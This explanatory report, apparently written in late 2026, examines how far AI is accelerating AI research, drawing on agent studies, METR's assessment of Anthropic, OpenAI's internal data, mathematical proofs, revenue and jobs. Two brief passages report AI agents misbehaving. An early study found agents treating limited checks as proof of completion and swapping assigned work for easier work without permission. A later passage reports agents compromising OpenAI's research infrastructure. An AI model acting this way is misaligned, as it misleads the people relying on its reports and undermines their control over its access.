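Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, are prominent sceptics of an intelligence explosion. They acknowledge this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and say they recruited collaborators with different views. Nearly all the same failures recurred when the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. The journalist Derek Thompson writes that the team reran the study in September with newer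 models and got similar results, but he does not say whether the newer papers came closer to acceptance.

Other researchers have described the same habits. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of nine agents on open scientific problems, examined 64 of their submissions. The agents treated limited checks as proof that they had finished, reported shortcomings instead of fixing them, and replaced the assigned work with something easier without permission. According to TechRadar, OpenAI also says its agents still struggle with research judgement.

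### How the research tasks differ

Newer models don't explain the contrast between these results and TasteVal. Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the two rejected papers, was close to the experts on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84. The agent software was different, but so was the work:

| | TasteVal | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A problem with a defined score | An open question |
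| Feedback during the work | A score for each submission | AI reviews of drafts |
| Time | Up to 120 hours | 120 hours, then 24 more |
| Human comparison | Experts under the same limits | Papers that took months |
| Final assessment | A computer scores the result | The original authors grade a paper |

The amount of time was similar, so task length is not the reason. The study by Kirgis and colleagues used a higher human standard, and a person given only six days might not have written an acceptable paper either, so the rejections are weaker evidence against the agents. But neither the standard nor the time limit explains the agents' poor reasoning or their decision to stop with money and hours left.

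The most important difference is probably that TasteVal provides a score, so a model that tries a bad idea finds out quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this helps by withholding the score and the practice data on four of their problems. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never tried this harder version, so they might have done worse too. The models also still knew that a score existed and could build their own tests to estimate it, whereas an agent with an open question first has to decide what would count as an answer.

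TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. However, the test measures agreement with researchers' opinions, not whether the chosen project would have succeeded, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points when it disagreed with them.

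Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the progress at AI companies depends on this kind of judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents to bring quick gains on any task with a score to improve, such as making existing systems cheaper to run, but doubt that these gains can lead to an intelligence explosion.

Agents' judgement could also improve. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues never accepted either agent's paper in their self-reviews. If AI can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could train better judgement by rewarding agents for satisfying such reviewers. But both papers were poor, so these rejections don't show whether the reviewers would accept good research.

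## Measurements from inside AI companies

Measuring how much AI speeds up the companies that build it requires those companies' own records, because benchmarks and outside trials can't show it. The public had seen very little of these records until autumn 2026. OpenAI reported on its research in September and again in November. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, between the two OpenAI reports.

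### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes their report at length, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code, and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

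The main result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's capability index, the AECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

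This estimate is more reliable than the ones people drew from Mythos Preview in April, because it covers a whole year and several later models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three that Anthropic has not released, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer unreleased models.

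Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which reflects only how well a trend fits the scores, because the scores themselves might be misleading.

METR says the acceleration might be smaller than it looks because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. It says the acceleration might also be larger, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. These reasons appear in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening.

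The estimated acceleration could depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose the index rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 28.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year and it had a slow start for unrelated reasons, the later pace would be only about 1.4 times normal.

METR's researchers do not seem to have found what they hoped or expected. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

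### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October. In the example above, the index gains an extra 13.5 points a year. AI would account for about 11 of those points, so without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR, which had Anthropic's figures for many kinds of training, says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute is the most obvious rival explanation, since models trained with more of it are generally better. But Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, and that growth is part of the old trend, so compute could explain a faster trend only if it had started growing faster.

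Other explanations remain, such as more staff, better data, more chips for experiments, or older research that finally produced results. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict METR's about training compute, because a company can also spend on staff, data and experiments.

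Nobody can compare Anthropic with a copy of itself that works without AI. In a July note, METR (2026) explained that crediting progress to AI also requires estimating how much human research and training compute contributed. Interviews and surveys at Anthropic were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but METR found them hard to interpret. Much of the other evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole.

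The 80% figure is therefore an informed guess. If the true share were half, AI would still be adding nearly 7 points a year in the example, which is a lot on top of 15. AI's contribution would be trivial only if the share or the acceleration were much smaller.

Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and seldom makes important contributions entirely by itself, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, chips or new algorithms, and found no strong evidence of a limit. But its view of the possible limits changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

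### Redactions and METR's independence

Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's conclusions did depend on redacted material, and it acknowledges that the public now has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

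Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is concerned about. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

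Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and notes that OpenAI has published more detailed data. McCandlish's argument seems strong for research methods, which a competitor could copy. It is weaker for estimates of the size of the acceleration, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions limited those estimates too. Still, competitors could learn from a detailed breakdown which kinds of research are producing results.

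METR depended on Anthropic in other ways. Anthropic invited it in, chose what to share, and assigned two employees who collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to want its progress to look fast. METR accepts free usage from AI companies but no payment. In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, partly for tracking recursive self-improvement.

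There is also evidence that METR doesn't simply repeat what Anthropic tells it. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, it said that Anthropic's public report from August had understated the acceleration. A company trying to impress investors with its speed would be unlikely to understate it.

### What OpenAI's agents can and cannot do

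OpenAI's November report estimates how often agents succeed at individual research tasks. Between March and October, their estimated success rate doubled to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The tasks are more realistic than a benchmark's because researchers actually gave them to agents.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Three of the figures below come from OpenAI, and the other two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

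| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

In broader categories, TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

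These differences also make the overall trend harder to interpret. Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and the code for running finished models. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks, agents will succeed on 36% overall. If it makes up 60%, they will succeed on 57%, even though they have not improved at either. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase. The trend could also understate improvement if researchers trust better agents with harder work.

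In its September report, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, so these figures are also estimates.

Researchers are using agents much more. By October, each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays every day, 11 times as much as in May, and the median researcher's usage would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices. But these numbers measure how much work agents do, which could rise quickly without research going much faster.

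OpenAI's interviews give a better indication of where research ideas come from. Researchers said people had supplied all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. AI therefore seems to have begun contributing ideas in pretraining, but the evidence is a handful of recollections.

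### Why the two companies' growth rates differ

iXBT also reports that, on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The ratio is 1.17, which seems to imply a much smaller acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. But the two ratios compare different things:

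| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Recent growth | Since October 2025 | Since August 2025 |
| Compared with | Anthropic's own growth from March 2024 to October 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024 |
| Index | AECI for both periods | OpenAI's version for one, Epoch AI's for the other |
| Ratio | 1.9 | 1.17 |

The periods in the OpenAI comparison overlap, which can make an acceleration look smaller than it is. If an index rose by 12 points in one year and 16 in the next, its average growth would be 14 points a year. Comparing the second year with that average would give a ratio of 1.14, although growth had risen by a third from the first year to the second.

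The choice of index probably explains less. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's models gained about 17 points a year between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, close to the 16.4 on OpenAI's version. Anthropic's released models gained about 30 points a year on Anthropic's index between June and September 2026, so they do seem to have been improving faster, at least over those few months.

If OpenAI's figure leaves out unreleased models, that explains some of the difference, but adding the newest ones raised Anthropic's ratio only from 1.7 to 1.9. If Naam is right that Anthropic was catching up, some of its growth is a one-off gain that OpenAI could not have had because it started from a stronger position.

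Safety measures may also have slowed OpenAI down. In July it temporarily shut down a system it used for training, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply. In August it restricted work on Astra further. Computing power for models of that class fell by another 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI has not estimated how much these measures affected its models' progress.

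The comparison is a reason to be cautious about METR's 80% estimate. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents alone could nearly double the pace of progress, OpenAI's scores should show more of that acceleration. Anthropic might use agents more effectively, or OpenAI's gains might not have reached its finished models yet. Or something particular to Anthropic might explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

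### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Companies also report much larger numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In informal Slack polls in October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

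Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. In criticizing Anthropic's earlier risk report, METR had pointed out similar problems with a staff survey, such as its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

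Even if the polls were accurate, research would not necessarily go 12 times faster, because AI doesn't speed up every part of it equally. If coding took up half of a researcher's week and AI made it instant, the researcher could complete only twice as many similar projects. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures.

Anthropic's staff also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Such tasks made up 27% of the work Claude assisted with, according to an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers described in HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*.

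### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

In July, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to calculate how much the extra code was worth. Kwa (2026) defines researcher uplift as the factor by which a researcher's total output increases. He starts with a standard economic formula:

research output = (code)ᵝ × (other work)¹⁻ᵝ

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median answer of the people he asked. He also assumes that AI helps only with code. Each doubling of code then multiplies research output by 1.41. Eight times as much code is three doublings, so the uplift is 2.83.

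The answer is quite sensitive to β. The uplift would be 4.3 if researchers had spent 70% of their time coding, and exactly 2 if they had spent a third. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

The formula also assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. In reality, extra code might be nearly useless without more planning, or it might make up for a lack of planning fairly well. Kwa therefore tries a more general formula, in which a number called the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other:

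| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the first formula) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution because researchers adjust how they spend their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they will spend less time coding, so to produce eight times as much code they must be coding extremely fast, which frees up time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time on it, and a much smaller speed-up can explain the same amount of code. The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly at about 7.4 times as much code, but the elasticity would matter more at a very different multiple.

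The weakest assumption behind all of this may be that researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits their research. Kwa notes that coding with AI can be fun and that people at METR produce a lot of barely useful code, for instance by redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. One reply to Kwa described something similar in product development, where people can test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. If much of the extra code is barely useful, the uplift could be far below 2.83.

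AI may also write longer code for the same result. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. He also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. Together, the two corrections reduce the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

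Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. At the end of 2025, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, and code per person was 2.5 times its old level. Over the next two quarters, it rose to 5.8 times and then eight times the old level. AI probably helps with other work too. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the first estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, but says others at METR disagree.

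More productive researchers still have to share the same chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of research and development depends on researcher uplift to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. If the 12-fold productivity in the Slack polls were real, research would be 3.9 times as fast by the same formula, above the top of METR's range.

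Kwa's 1.77 is close to the 1.9 that METR measured a few months later, but the match is weak confirmation. Kwa compared research in the second quarter of 2026 with research before coding agents, while METR compared model scores since October 2025 with scores from a period when AI was already helping somewhat. A different guess about how much time researchers used to spend coding would also have moved Kwa's result well away from METR's.

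## Discoveries, revenue and use

Public records are easier to check than METR's partly redacted report on Anthropic. Anyone can count reported software flaws or solved old mathematical problems, and Anthropic had to disclose its accounts before selling shares in November 2026.

### A change of slope

AI companies often announce discoveries, but it is hard to tell how much any one of them matters. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR instead plotted every public series of discoveries it could find and looked for a change of slope, taking January 2026 as a plausible date for AI's effects to become visible.

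This method doesn't require knowing which discoveries AI made. The total rises whether AI makes a discovery alone or helps a person make it sooner, but it also rises for unrelated reasons, such as more people looking for discoveries. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that some mistakes probably remained after its checks.

The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. The table covers Microsoft's products, the Firefox browser, and two widely used tools, cURL for transferring data and OpenSSL for encrypting it. The yearly rates assume that reports continue at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

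| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | at least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Many of the extra flaws are minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 10% more flaws that attackers are known to have exploited than in the six months before, while newly catalogued flaws rose by 45%. That gap may narrow, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

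METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running data series on algorithmic improvement. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers credit a language model with only one tiny speed-up. The series closest to AI research comes from a public contest to train nanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. AI is credited with five contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the progress. Contest records have fallen more regularly since September 2025, so some contestants may have used AI without saying so.

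Mathematics was harder to judge. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers on the repository arXiv in July, up from 377 in January, but a paper is not necessarily a discovery. METR also looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance, so nobody could choose the problems after seeing what AI can solve. By August, AI had helped settle one problem on Stephen Smale's 1998 list, and one and a half on Ben Green's list of 100.

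METR called this weak evidence of acceleration, and a rough calculation supports that. Mathematicians solved 13 of Green's problems between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. In the first eight months of 2026 they solved two more, one of them without any credit to AI, and half of another. Even if the half counts as a full solution, the old rate would produce three or more solutions in eight months about one time in eight.

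### The proofs of autumn 2026

The evidence from mathematics became much stronger in September, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and mathematicians had solved only one of the others since the list appeared in 2000. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

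On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which doesn't need an outside force acting on the fluid. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics and, like the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

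Few people had expected this so soon. Understanding AI reports that forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The solution of two Millennium problems in under three months, after one in the previous 26 years, is clear evidence that progress in mathematics has accelerated. The current pace is less clear, because companies release results in batches and can announce a discovery well after it was made.

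The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts certified it within a day, using separate programs to confirm that the steps were valid and that they proved the right statement. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. People can know that a mathematical answer is right without understanding it, but a company has no program that can certify a business plan nobody there understands.

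Claude worked with an expert, Levent Alpöge. In his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. So Alpöge chose the approach, and the problem was already 167 years old. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues did badly at a different kind of work, in which they had to decide what would count as a good answer.

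The proofs weaken the claim that AI only recombines what people already know. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that mathematicians found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. But it adds that the Riemann proof looked very different to Jonathan Keating of Oxford at first glance. Alpöge says the argument derives from a known one but depends on new ideas, some of them Claude's.

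People disagree about how far this ability extends. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including the work of improving AI. METR's records of algorithms are some evidence against his claim about improving AI, because each has an exact score, yet none had clearly sped up. But those records end in August, before the most impressive proofs.

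Most mathematicians' work had changed much less, at least until the spring. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026), an analysis from June, found that the number of papers had grown sharply in AI itself but only slightly in most other fields. Established authors were named on more papers, but the increase disappeared when Brand divided the credit among co-authors. Brand also had GPT-5.4 check 4,800 published proofs. If anything, errors were more common in 2025 than in earlier years, and some were simple algebra mistakes that a chatbot could have caught. Many authors were apparently not using AI even to check their work, which is an example of slow diffusion.

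### Why the fields differ

METR offers four possible explanations for the differences between fields, and they affect how much weight each trend deserves.

Spending probably matters most for the rise in vulnerabilities found, since people find more flaws when they look harder. In April, Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in free usage of Claude Mythos Preview for finding and fixing them. The rise therefore reflects a large new effort as well as better models. Spending is a less convincing explanation for the nanoGPT results. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek has remarked that people have used a great many tokens on that contest with little result.

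Another possibility is that some fields are harder for AI, either because companies have trained their models less for them or because of the work itself. For example, testing an idea for training a model requires a training run. But difficulty doesn't explain everything. In January, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that a simple model had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. METR had expected their technique to produce a visible acceleration and is somewhat puzzled that it hasn't.

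Companies' choices about what to disclose may explain part of the puzzle. An AI company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret, but a famous proof is good publicity. Public records would then understate progress in AI research and show nearly everything the companies achieve in mathematics. Companies can also stop outsiders from using their models for AI research, and Anthropic deliberately made Claude Fable 5 less useful for developing frontier models. METR's later finding that Anthropic had sped up is consistent with this explanation.

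The last explanation is poor data, which tends to hide an acceleration. Gurobi, which makes software for planning and scheduling problems, publishes one speed comparison a year, so its record could not yet show a change in 2026. A long-running contest to compress a large sample of Wikipedia has had no new record since October 2023. Because so much data is missing or secret, the flat trend in algorithms is only weak evidence against a feedback loop inside AI companies.

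### What customers pay for

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A company that keeps paying for AI presumably gets something useful from it. Revenue therefore reflects both how capable AI is and how widely it is used, although it can't show how much each contributes.

Companies usually report revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, a pace that would increase it more than sixfold over a full year.

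This apparent acceleration could arise without either company's growth rate rising. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, from $11 billion to $40 billion, and 4.8-fold in the second, to $190 billion. The combined growth rate rises only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd pointed out in the spring that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. He wrote that the important question was whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast after overtaking OpenAI.

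So far, Anthropic's revenue growth seems to be slowing. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives figures from the company's filing that imply revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from 145% to 47%. At the lower rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, but that is much closer to OpenAI's usual pace than to Anthropic's.

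One quarter is a short record. Slower revenue growth also does not necessarily mean that use is growing more slowly. If a company halves its prices and customers use twice as much, its revenue stays the same. An investor quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* expects competition to push prices down.

Other figures in the filing are strong evidence that AI use is spreading among businesses. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before.

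OpenAI's revenue stopped growing, at least for a while. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Epoch AI had found that its revenue grew 3.2-fold a year from the end of 2023 to August 2025. At that rate, the run rate would have risen by about a fifth in two months, and OpenAI missed its internal target by about that much.

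The stall in OpenAI's revenue is poor evidence that AI has stopped improving. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that sales surged after GPT-6 came out in September, and largely blames the slowdown on the lacklustre reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI's rivals were also winning customers, and one company's revenue can stall while its models and the whole market improve. Anthropic's fourth-quarter results will show whether spending moved from OpenAI to Anthropic or slowed at both.

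Run rates are also loosely defined. Forlini notes that a company can base one on a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI adds revenue from current subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. In September, news reports put its run rate at about $70 billion, but within weeks the figure was $50 billion. *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the higher figure included all the revenue from sales through partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's. Comparing September's figure with November's $50 billion would therefore wrongly suggest that revenue had collapsed.

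Revenue can also overstate what AI is worth to customers if investors are covering part of the cost. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. Some of its customers might use much less if they had to pay the full cost.

### Users and share prices

Sam Altman said on 29 September that 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT every week (Engadget, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*, 2026), up from 900 million in late February (CTV News). Very few products have spread so widely so fast, although OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 and got there about seven months late (The Next Web, *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026).

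User counts measure how widely AI has spread but not how much people rely on it. Someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as a programmer who runs agents all day. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported just over 50 million subscribers, or about one user in 18. User counts are an even worse guide to capability, because they will level off as the supply of new users runs out, however good the models become.

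Share prices are even harder to interpret. CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává* reports that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, lost 25.5% of its value in November, and that the Nasdaq index had its worst November since 2008. That was also the month of the Riemann proof. Nvidia fell another 8% on 4 December, after the news about OpenAI's revenue.

The autumn sell-off may not have reflected investors' views of the technology itself. An analyst quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* attributed all of it to fears that AI would earn less than hoped. Nvidia also had problems specific to the company, including a Senate hearing about smuggled chips.

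Share prices depend on how profits compare with expectations, which were already extremely high. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) presents several independent estimates, which imply that AI revenue must grow five- to sixfold by 2030, or roughly 50% a year for four years, to justify companies' spending on data centres. If revenue grew by 30% a year instead, AI would still be one of the fastest-growing industries in the world, but many of its investors would lose money. Investors could also lose money if AI succeeded but competition lowered prices so much that the benefits went to customers. The sell-off did not affect every AI company equally. In early December, Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above the price at which the company had sold them a few weeks earlier.

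## Employment and productivity records

A company that spends heavily on AI may be replacing staff with it or getting more work from the same people. Payrolls and employment statistics might show which is happening, though the company's spending doesn't. Forecasters disagree widely about what those records will show.

### Replacement, slower hiring or rearranged work

The most alarming predictions are that AI will replace workers rapidly. Amodei, for example, forecast that half of entry-level office jobs might disappear by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of his company, has since modelled several scenarios for the US economy. The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) reports that white-collar unemployment in 2030 would be 2.9% if AI replaces little office work, 4.5% if it replaces much more, and 17.9% if capabilities advance exceptionally quickly. In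 the extreme scenario, workers' share of national income also falls from about 60% to 45%, although the economy is much larger. The model assumes how capable AI becomes and how widely firms use it, so it can't show which scenario is likely.

Others expect slower change, with employers leaving jobs unfilled more often than they dismiss people. IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could displace around 9% of US workers over a decade, though many of them would find other work. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects net job losses of less than "2-4%" over five years.

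Work could also change a great deal while the number of jobs hardly falls, which is roughly the view of the consultancy McKinsey. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the US could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, but that about 11 million people in declining occupations may need to find new ones. Only about one worker in seven could make such a move with little or no retraining.

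If AI replaces workers quickly, layoffs and unemployment should rise. If it slows hiring instead, it would mainly reduce the number of young people in office jobs, because they depend most on new openings. If it only rearranges work, people will change tasks and occupations while total employment stays steady.

### How researchers look for AI's effect

Researchers can't observe the same economy without AI, so most compare occupations. They start with each occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could perform or assist. The most widely used ratings come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model could save that much time by itself, and half if it would need extra software. If an occupation has ten tasks, of which four count fully and two count half, its exposure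 is 50%.

Researchers then use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. Here is an imaginary example with young workers in two occupations:

| Occupation | Jobs in November 2022 | Jobs in June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (high exposure) | 100,000 | 92,000 | −8% |
| Plumbing (low exposure) | 100,000 | 103,000 | +3% |
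| Difference | | | −11 points |

The 3% growth among plumbers is an estimate of how much customer service would have grown without AI. At that rate, customer service would have 103,000 young workers, 11,000 more than it does. Anything that affects both occupations equally, such as a recession, cancels out. The method fails if something other than AI affected one occupation more than the other.

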